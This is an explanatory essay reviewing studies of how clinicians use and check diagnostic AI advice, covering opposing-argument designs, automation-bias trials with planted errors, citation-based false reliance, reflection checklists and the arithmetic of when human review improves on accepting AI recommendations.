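*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes software that gives the clinician the role of a judge. It presents two diagnoses and a case for each, without recommending either. In the "alternative" version, a single system generates both arguments. In the "antagonist" version, two systems each generate an argument for a different diagnosis.

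A companion paper, Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025), explains that the arguments aim to persuade and are not necessarily factual. If the software would produce an equally good argument for an embolism whether or not the man had one, the quality of the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the facts in the argument can count as evidence, and the doctor has to check those herself.

In the group's first experiment, reported in *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. They recorded a diagnosis without help, then saw two heatmaps, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture, and could change their answer. Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident, but their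 accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because two opposing explanations were a lot to take in. The researchers compared each clinician's answers before and after the heatmaps, so a second look at the X-ray could explain some of the gain.

A larger study of medical students and clinicians in Milan compares both judicial versions with an ordinary recommendation. Each participant chooses between two diagnoses in ten written cases, five with a single recommendation and five with opposing arguments. Fregosi predicts that the single recommendation will produce higher accuracy, which seems plausible. The recommendation is right in 80% of cases, so a participant who always follows it will score 80%. Participants who see opposing arguments are not told which diagnosis the software rates as more likely, so they must choose correctly more than 80% of the time to do better. Fregosi expects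 the opposing arguments to increase clinicians' confidence and their sense that the decision is their own.

The researchers were still collecting data in 2025. Even good results would need careful interpretation, because every participant sees the ordinary recommendations first and may improve with practice. One of the two diagnoses in the judicial cases is also always correct, whereas a hospital's software could present two wrong ones.

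One system and two differ in how clinicians perceive them as well as in accuracy. Fregosi suggests that clinicians may see a disagreement between two systems as similar to one between experts, but regard a single system that argues both ways as incoherent. However, if a hospital ran the same language model twice with different instructions, the apparent experts would share the same training and blind spots. The doctor should find out whether the two systems have different evidence before treating their disagreement as informative.

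Other designs introduce dissent without giving both sides equal space. Fregosi and colleagues describe "reflection machines", which raise counterarguments to the user's first idea, and "dissenting explanations", in which developers train models to disagree instead of converging on one answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite some support from outside medicine, a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

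Multi-agent systems can also change the facts of the case. Several language models, or several copies of one, propose diagnoses, alter a finding and check which diagnosis still ranks first. In the man's case, they might replace his clear X-ray with one that shows a patch in the lung. This should make embolism less likely and pneumonia more likely. If embolism stays first, the other evidence for it may be very strong, or the system may have ignored the X-ray. Staying first therefore counts in a diagnosis's favour only if the doctor knows how much the change should have affected its likelihood. The altered cases also need checking, because language models in the earlier tests often failed to make valid changes to exam cases.

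### Suggestions in intensive care

Supplying alternatives is most useful if clinicians would not otherwise consider them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in intensive care. They observed six care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud while planning treatment. Each fellow worked through four real sepsis cases taken from hospital records, three with AI and one without.

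The researchers built seven screens from the records of similar patients. One listed what was unusual about the case, and others gave a risk score or a recommended treatment. On the interactive screens, a doctor could select a plan and see how often other clinicians had chosen it and what had happened to their patients.

The fellows rarely had several workable treatments in mind. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest this may be because the fellows often handled uncertainty by gathering information. For example, they might give a small amount of fluid and see how the patient responded. This can be good practice, but it differs from comparing two explanations before treating, and the small dose is itself a treatment that could harm some patients.

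Mentioning a treatment on the screen could lead doctors to consider it. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw a screen that mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them, and nine of those did. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. Because the comparison group was so small, some of the gap could be due to chance. The study shows that the screens changed what doctors considered, but it did not measure whether their decisions were right, so it does not show that their patients would have done better.

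Fellows sometimes considered a plan regardless of what the screen showed about it, so a poor option could also gain attention. They could also drop a reasonable one. One fellow who wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics selected that plan, remarked that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. The other clinicians may have had good reasons for avoiding the plan, or their patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture.

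In complex cases, fellows most wanted statistics from identifiable groups of similar patients, which one fellow called "true data". These statistics are easier to understand than a recommendation, but they can be confounded in the way described earlier. A screen that compares survival under two plans can therefore look like the results of a trial but be much less reliable.

The screen of unusual features gave clinicians a question to resolve instead of a plan. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw this spent extra time going back over her findings to resolve the contradiction, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre, and nobody knows which group was right.

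### When a list narrows the options

The most direct evidence on lists of alternatives comes from an experiment with 101 radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked them to write a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, all of which included a scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

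| | AI's first answer right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Followed the first answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others, whereas a single line of reasoning leaves them free to consider other diagnoses when it seems wrong. One patient had a melanoma in her eye that had spread, but the list offered only metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory condition, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, so any choice from it would have been wrong.

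Missing diagnoses explain only part of the poor result. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases and ranked it first in 13, so in three cases a radiologist could have found it further down. Radiologists often followed the first answer when it was wrong, which suggests that many treated it as the recommendation and gave little weight to the rest of the list. In the earlier checklist experiment, a list without the right diagnosis did little harm, but those checklists did not rank one diagnosis above the others.

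The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the list is also less clear than the main result suggests. GPT-4's first answer was right in 13 cases with the list and 16 with step-by-step reasoning, so the radiologists in the second group had better advice. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it disappeared in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 78% without AI. The rates at which radiologists followed wrong answers come from only four to seven cases per format, and the set of cases differed between formats.

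So the study shows that a longer list need not make doctors more critical of the first item, though it doesn't show that listing alternatives is harmful. Weak items may even make the first one look better, as grilled fish did for pizza in the experiment on children's dinners. One of the intensive care fellows wanted the software to delete options that no reasonable doctor would choose. That would save time and remove the weak ones, but it would also give the software more control over what the doctor considers.

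### Whose alternatives, and when

The doctor can keep some of that control by writing down her own hypotheses before she opens the software's list. She can then consider any the software adds without losing track of any it omits. Some fellows wanted to see a patient's unusual features only after they had formed their own impression. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may look through the software's alternatives only to dismiss them.

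As a compromise, the clinician can write down two hypotheses, without choosing between them, before opening the software's list. No trial has tested this approach on its own, but it keeps her ideas separate from the software's while she is still undecided. When she has no idea what is wrong, or the patient is getting worse quickly, she has more to gain from seeing the list immediately.

The clinician also needs to know where the alternatives come from. The software that reported sepsis had no record of the man's swollen calf, so if it also presents a case for embolism, that case can't include the calf. Using two copies of the software would leave the same gap. An alternative generated from the same record may suggest an explanation she hadn't considered, but it doesn't add an independent observation.

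Miller's mock-up shows evidence that the system already has. Software could also list relevant findings that nobody has recorded. For embolism, the screen could show that swelling in one calf would support the diagnosis and that the record contains nothing about the patient's legs. The doctor would then have a reason to examine them.

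## What trials show about clinicians' accuracy

No published trial seems to have tested the practice as a whole. Such a trial would randomly assign some clinicians to write down and compare rivals to an AI's recommendation and others to use the same AI as usual, then score both groups' decisions. Without one, nobody can say how many wrong recommendations the practice catches or how many right ones it leads clinicians to abandon. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which doctors reflected on a diagnosis without AI, and from others in which they received wrong AI advice without being asked to compare it with a rival.

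### Trials that come close

In some studies clinicians used AI and wrote down alternatives, but because everyone wrote, the results can't show whether writing helped. Examples are the Everett trial and *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a randomized study from Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. In the Dokkyo study, physicians had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses for each of 16 written cases, and half of the participants also saw an AI's list of ten. A later analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found that physicians with the list filled 92.8% of the answer spaces and those without it filled 91.9%, but the diagnoses of those with the list matched the AI's more often. The list apparently replaced some of their own ideas without lengthening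 their answers, although the limit of three diagnoses left little room for additions.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* comes closer to testing a check on the AI. Physicians read a patient's history with an AI's list of possible diagnoses, and one group also had to judge how much to trust the AI. That group's diagnoses were no more accurate than the other's, and it overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The study was not fully randomized. It also tested a weaker check than comparing rival explanations, since a doctor can judge how much to trust a list without considering what is missing from it.

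In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so how influenced students felt did not indicate whether the AI had helped them. All the students had heard a lecture on AI's limitations beforehand. No group skipped the first ranking, so the effect of ranking before consulting the AI is unknown here too.

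*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a similar habit for scientists who work with AI, outlines a better trial. It would compare the habit with unrestricted use of the AI, a generic checklist and a delay of the same length, on tasks that contain known flaws. In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, a 30-second wait worked about as well as answering first, so without the matched delay, a benefit from slowing down could be mistaken for a benefit from comparing rival explanations.

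The trial would also have to be large. Suppose clinicians reach the right decision in 50% of cases where the AI is wrong, and comparing rival explanations raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly 390 decisions about wrong advice in each of two groups. If each physician saw three wrong recommendations, that would take about 130 physicians per group, or more if some physicians are consistently better than others at spotting errors. The two randomized trials of wrong advice described below had 44 and 72 physicians across all their groups.

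### Reflection and checklists without AI

Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments on reflection in 2010. As *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes it, 36 physicians in their first or second year of training evaluated six written cases and then diagnosed eight more as quickly as they could. Four of the eight resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. The second-year physicians were more likely to get these wrong (p = 0.03), apparently because the earlier diagnosis came to mind too easily. For the last four cases, the physicians followed a structure meant to make them reflect, and were right more often than when they hurried (p = 0.006). Because the comparison is with hurried diagnosis, it doesn't show that the structure is better than ordinary careful thought.

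A 2016 systematic review of 28 studies found guided reflection the most consistently successful of the methods it covered, with benefits across five studies, nearly all in students and junior doctors. But in a 2018 experiment by Lambe and colleagues, it did not help the 186 students who took part. Lambe and colleagues suggest this may be because students reason analytically even when asked for a first impression, so the comparison group may have been reflecting too. If so, reflection should do more for experienced doctors who recognize a pattern at a glance or quickly judge an alert plausible. No one has tested this with AI alerts.

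The best overall estimate comes from Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. They combined controlled experiments on checklists, structured reflection and similar tools that a clinician could use at work. Results varied a great deal across the 29 studies (2,732 participants), but much less after they dropped three studies that had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. In the remaining 26, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). On a test where clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be a gain of 3 points. No type of participant or tool showed a clearly larger benefit.

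Teaching people about bias and relying on them to remember it later has worked less well. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reported on 191 medical students, 145 of whom attended a 90-minute seminar on forcing strategies. Three weeks later, the students diagnosed test cases, some of which had a second, less obvious diagnosis. Of the students who had attended the seminar, 52% looked for the second diagnosis, compared with 48% of those who had not. The study did not assign students at random, but a large benefit would probably still have shown.

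People who habitually look for another explanation can also find one that isn't there. In an earlier study of forcing strategies, students often reported a second diagnosis in cases that had only one, 53% of the time in one group and 32% in another. A doctor who routinely doubts AI answers could likewise reject correct ones.

Even a prompt at the moment of decision doesn't reliably help. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield tested a cognitive forcing tool on doctors in a randomized trial with online cases and found no measurable reduction in errors. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* is more favourable, and says that making clinicians generate alternatives before they commit to a diagnosis has "shown promise" against anchoring.

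#### Lack of knowledge or lack of care

These results would make sense if many errors came from not knowing enough, which pausing can't fix. The psychologist Geoffrey Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching doctors to recognize biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganize what they know has small but consistent benefits. He repeats the first point in *The stories the data can tell* (2026), a commentary on *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 58 students diagnosed written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. The results suggested that the finding misled students by making them stop too early, which is the kind of error a pause should prevent. But Norman reports that students correctly diagnosed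 only 27% of the cases without such a finding.

One experiment by Mamede's group suggests that comparing rival diagnoses can give doctors the knowledge they lack about how diseases differ. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), 91 residents at eight Brazilian hospitals first practised on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing and contrasting the possible diagnoses with feedback. A week later, the researchers primed them to think of a particular disease and then gave them cases that resembled it but had other causes. The resemblance misled residents less on the set of diseases they had practised on. This result supports using such comparisons in training, but a doctor on a ward gets no feedback while comparing diagnoses, and the patient may have a disease the doctor has never compared with others.

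#### Has any controlled trial supported a pause?

Staal and colleagues combined controlled experiments on structured reflection and found a small benefit to accuracy on test cases. Réa-Neto and Vieira's statement that no controlled trial supports cognitive pauses is therefore too strong if a pause means any structured reflection and the outcome is that kind of accuracy. But they had a narrower idea in mind, a few questions that a team asks at admission, at handover or when a patient unexpectedly gets worse. Their claim seems right for those pauses and for patient outcomes.

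Réa-Neto and Vieira could easily have missed reflection experiments, because both of their PubMed queries required terms for critical care, and most of these experiments used written cases and trainees outside intensive care. The two queries returned 63 records in total. They also followed up references, and they say that they did not aim for completeness.

Forcing strategies may help less on a ward than in an experiment. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, a 2026 review, points out that they need the same mental capacity that stress and time pressure use up. Doctors may therefore be least able to reflect when they most need to. The review found better evidence for team-based strategies, which don't depend on clinicians noticing their own fixation.

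### When researchers plant errors in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, shows what can happen without a comparison procedure. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

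The physicians who were offered flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages include the three cases with correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases it affected.

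The score also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, so physicians in both groups had to do part of a comparison. Doing so did not protect them. They may have taken both the evidence and the diagnosis from the model.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result is the ordinary effect of wrong information. On this view, a false laboratory result or a mistaken referral letter would also have lowered the scores, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't rule this out because no group received the same errors from a human source. *Do as AI say* gives the objection some support. In that study, physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person, and they often failed to dismiss wrong advice under either label. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to follow it.

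Half of the recommendations to the second group were wrong, which the physicians had no reason to expect from a model that usually does well on written cases. Someone who reasonably trusts a source that is right nine times in ten will be badly misled if it is suddenly right only half the time. To demonstrate a bias towards machines, a trial would have to find that physicians trust an AI more than its record justifies, or more than they trust an equally accurate colleague.

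The objection concerns the cause of the problem more than its seriousness, since a patient is no safer if any source could have misled the doctor. But the cause affects the remedy. A warning about machines might be enough if physicians trust machines too much, but if any plausible statement can mislead them, they need a way to test the statement itself, which is a better argument for comparing rival explanations.

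#### A warning light

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. All the physicians could see the recommendations, but a randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, beside each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The group with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

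Qazi and colleagues describe this as a behavioural nudge, but the light also gave physicians new information. If three other models rated a recommendation poorly, the physician learned something about that case even if she didn't think harder about it. The benefit may therefore have come from a second opinion. A trial could separate the two effects by giving one group a light that prompts them to stop and think but is the same for every case.

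The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The three models did not help make the planted errors, so they had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light could still be green. A red light would be a good reason for a doctor to spend time on a full comparison, but a green light would be a weaker reason to skip it.

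### When a citation seems to support the answer

Many newer medical AI tools show the sources for their answers, which should make them easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

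Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The clinicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. These counts can also be split by whether CORA was right.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Physician right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of those 44 ended in a right answer. The physicians had read and judged each cited passage, but this never led them to an answer other than their first one or CORA's. A doctor who compares only her own view with the AI's is in the same position if both are wrong, so she needs a rival explanation from another source.

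In the other 48, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. Physicians who started with a wrong answer also switched to CORA's right one more often when a passage seemed to support it (77%) than when none did (34%).

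The 35% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 17% to 53%. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations and had no group that saw CORA's answers without them. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more willing both to switch and to see support in the passage. The study also used only questions for which the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set. Where the sources are thinner, physicians may see more citations that only look relevant.

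Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble telling a passage that establishes an answer from one that is only about the right disease or drug. The question they had to answer may have contributed, because it asked whether a passage supported CORA's answer without asking them to compare that answer with an alternative. If a passage about rosacea describes redness, it supports a diagnosis of rosacea but does little to distinguish between two types of rosacea that both cause redness. Each of the 48 physicians' right answers could have served as the alternative. Asking "Does this passage favour the AI's answer over yours?" might have led physicians to keep some of them, and this would be easy to test.

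Citations may also fail because checking them properly is hard. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Checking whether an answer is right remains difficult even when a highlighted passage makes it easy to confirm that the topic matches.

### Explanations for lay people and physicians

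In a study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues compared nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, as they used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. On those figures, explanations would raise lay people's accuracy on average only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Digital Health Insights reports that explanations often made people more confident in wrong answers, even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations poor.

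Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, so clinical experience, as well as textbook knowledge, seems to protect against it. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

That is hard to reconcile with the trials by Chanda and by Qazi, in which physicians' accuracy fell considerably when the advice was wrong. Differences between the tasks may explain this. An experienced doctor looking at a skin condition has evidence independent of the AI's explanation. Chanda's participants had only a written question, and the citations might have carried more authority than their own memory. This is a guess, but a trial that gave the same physicians both kinds of support could test it.

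Xu's physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming a view, and most when the suggestion came with an explanation. This supports having clinicians write down their own view first more clearly than the Everett trial did, but it leaves open whether the habit improves accuracy overall. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a 2026 research agenda, still lists as a priority question how the order of these steps affects the number of diagnoses clinicians consider.

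### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers plant errors because a good model makes too few for a small trial to study. But natural errors tend to occur on cases that are also hard for people. Unaided physicians did worse on the questions that CORA got wrong, and the doctors in the melanoma study did worse on the lesions that its AI got wrong. A planted error can fall on a case that most physicians would have gotten right without help.

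Trials with planted errors therefore probably exaggerate how much wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy, since physicians would get more of these cases right on their own. They probably also exaggerate how much a careful review could help. A doctor who already knows the right diagnosis may only need reminding of it. On a case that a strong model got wrong, she may not think of the right diagnosis at all, or may not know how to tell it from the wrong one.

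Cusacovich and colleagues tested their software in 260 simulated consultations with 13 family physicians, using the suggestions it actually produced, including its errors. Physicians who could see the suggestions included the right diagnosis among their three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for those who could not. The results for wrong suggestions were inconclusive. Consultations took about 11% longer with the software. One researcher worked for the company that makes it, and the comparison group had no reference books or search engine, so the benefit over normal practice may be smaller.

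### As AI gets better on its own

Reviewing an AI's recommendations is less useful when the AI makes fewer errors, and AI alone often outscores physicians who use it. In an early randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, a British replication, found a larger benefit from access: physicians scored 73.7% with the model and 66.3% without it. Those with access still scored 21.3 points below the model alone, partly because they put only 30% of the case questions to it directly.

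In the CORA study, the AI was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians reviewing its answers were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. They were right in 34% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 10% of those where it was right. At those rates, review improves on following the AI only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. A method that helped physicians keep more right answers would lower that threshold. Comparing rival explanations might do this, or it might give physicians more reasons to doubt good advice.

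Epocrates reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, or teams that physicians control, in five cognitive tasks. That is a forecast, but the trials so far give little reason to assume that adding a human reviewer always improves the result. But exam scores count every error equally, so a doctor who overrules ten harmless recommendations to stop one fatal overdose would score worse, even though her patients might be better off.

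### Written cases and real patients

Trials with real patients have mostly tested simpler decisions. In the Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez describes, which included nearly 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. In both trials, the AI drew attention to something a doctor could then look at directly. Doctors were not asked to write down a rival cause in either trial, and neither trial measured deaths from cancer.

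Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to check it. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. But if the loss of skill is real, an experiment with doctors new to AI would overstate how well they could check it after a few years of use.

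Most of the physicians in these trials worked from a written case with no patient waiting. In an editorial on the Jabbour study, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the time pressure of ordinary practice to make automation bias worse. Seeing more options can also add to clinicians' mental load. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, six physicians, most of them in a group that saw several possible treatments, found the divergent suggestions confusing or uncomfortable.

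Written cases also leave out the doctor's main advantage over the software, which is being able to examine the patient. In nearly all of these trials, the physician and the AI worked from the same text, so the physician could do better only by reasoning better about it. The doctor treating the man with low blood pressure overruled the software because she had seen his swollen calf, which the software had no record of. In a written case, either both of them would have had that finding or neither would. Researchers would have to run the trial on a ward to find out how often comparing explanations sends clinicians back to the patient for a finding like that.

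## What a completed comparison guarantees and how to audit it

In her note on the man with low blood pressure, the doctor lists sepsis, embolism and cardiac failure, gives the evidence for each and ranks embolism first. If she has done this well, a colleague can see which explanations she considered. Anyone who accepts the figures she wrote down has to accept the ranking, because it follows from them. A colleague who disagrees can say exactly where, for example that clear X-rays are more common in sepsis than she thinks.

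Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains why such reasons matter to patients with an imagined case in which an opaque AI recommends removing both of a woman's breasts. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the AI is and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranked this treatment above the others, so they have little to deliberate about. A comparison gives the doctor her own reasons to discuss with the patient. To make the choice, they still have to combine evidence about what will probably happen with what the patient values, as Holm says of AI output.

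The comparison also doesn't guarantee that the decision is right.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the general reason in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), where he criticized inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. We can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and if all of those are false, we have picked the best of a bad lot. To conclude that the best hypothesis on the list is probably true, we need to believe that the truth is probably on the list, and comparing the listed hypotheses with each other can't establish that.

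Suppose the doctor had never thought of embolism. Her figures for the other two explanations would be unchanged, and she would work through the same imaginary patients.

| | Sepsis | Cardiac failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Those with a swollen calf and a clear X-ray | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The probability of sepsis is now 5 in 7 (71%), up from about 6% when embolism was on the list. Her arithmetic is correct and her note looks as thorough as before. But 71% is well above the 50% threshold at which the fluid bolus seemed worthwhile, so she would give two litres of fluid to a man who probably has a clot.

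The two findings have not raised the probability of sepsis, which was already 71% (500 in 700) before she looked at the calf or the X-ray. They left it unchanged because each explanation predicts both findings together in only 1% of patients. An embolism would produce them in 24%. The low figure for both explanations is a warning that should prompt her to ask what would make a swollen calf and a clear X-ray unsurprising. It does not show that she has missed something, because any combination of findings becomes improbable once a doctor describes it in enough detail.

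She could also add a column for "something else". Suppose she gives it a prior of 10% and splits the remaining 90% between sepsis and cardiac failure in the same proportions as before. She then has to say how often "something else" would produce these findings. If she says 1%, the probability of sepsis is 64%. If she says 24%, which is the right figure for an embolism, it falls to 19%. The decision about the bolus therefore depends on a number she can't estimate without knowing what the other cause is. The column is still useful as a reminder that the other probabilities assume the cause is one of those listed.

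One reply Van Fraassen considered is that people are good at thinking of true hypotheses, perhaps because of evolution or training. He did not accept this for scientific theories, but it is more plausible in medicine, where most patients have a disease that someone has already described and taught. In medicine it can also be checked. In the experiment by Lambe and colleagues, more than a quarter of the students' lists were bad lots, because they omitted the right diagnosis. Experienced doctors would presumably do better, though perhaps not much better on the cases that a good AI gets wrong.

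In another reply, Peter Lipton argued in 1993 that ranking hypotheses reliably takes a good deal of true background knowledge, and that people who have that knowledge are unlikely to be hopeless at coming up with hypotheses. This argument works better for a scientific community than for one doctor at night, who may know how sepsis and cardiac failure differ and still not think of a clot. Lipton also pointed out that comparing a hypothesis with its negation always puts the truth on the list. But "not sepsis" is the same as the "something else" column, so its number is still missing.

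A last reply is that we often have to choose. Van Fraassen answered that being forced to choose can make it reasonable to act on the best available hypothesis, but cannot make that hypothesis more likely to be true. For a doctor, this is more a help than an objection. She can treat the man for an embolism tonight without believing the diagnosis is settled, and she keeps it open to revision by writing in her note what would change the plan.

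### Bad figures, bad data and late reasons

Even a complete list can give the wrong answer. Changing three of the doctor's guesses together lowered the probability of embolism from 91% to 25%, and the altered table was as consistent as the original.

The data may also be wrong for everyone who reads the chart. Suppose someone filed another patient's clear X-ray under this man's name. If his own X-ray is not clear, the probabilities in the same table are 56% for embolism and 23% for sepsis, which makes the antibiotics much easier to justify. Finding the error would require information from outside the existing record, such as a new examination or a repeat X-ray.

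The hardest fault to detect from a doctor's note is that she wrote her reasons after making her choice. A doctor who has already decided to follow the alert can pick the three figures that favour sepsis, mention embolism, and reject it. Her note would have the same entries as an honest one. Reasons written late can still be good, and a colleague can still contest them. But they give little evidence of whether comparing explanations affected what she did, so anyone evaluating the practice needs to know when she wrote each part.

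### When review beats accepting every recommendation

A single case can't show whether the practice is worthwhile. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A hospital that accepts every recommendation is then right in a share *a* too. If its clinicians review every recommendation instead, they abandon a share *l* of the right ones (the loss rate) and replace a share *r* of the wrong ones with a right decision (the rescue rate). They are right in

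*a* × (1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

of cases. This is higher than *a* only if

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *l*.

The formula counts every abandoned recommendation as an error, so it overcounts errors when several treatments are acceptable. An example is a set of 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| | Loss rate 5% | Loss rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected, at a 30% rescue rate | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
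| Right recommendations abandoned | 45 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Accuracy after review | 88.5% | 91.2% |

Clinicians catch the same number of errors in both columns. Review does harm in one of them because there are nine times as many right recommendations to wrongly overturn as wrong ones to correct. For review to help, the rescue rate has to be more than nine times the loss rate. That threshold rises to 19 times if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 99 times if it is right 99% of the time. Clinicians whose review improves results with this year's software could therefore worsen them with a more accurate version next year, even if they review just as well.

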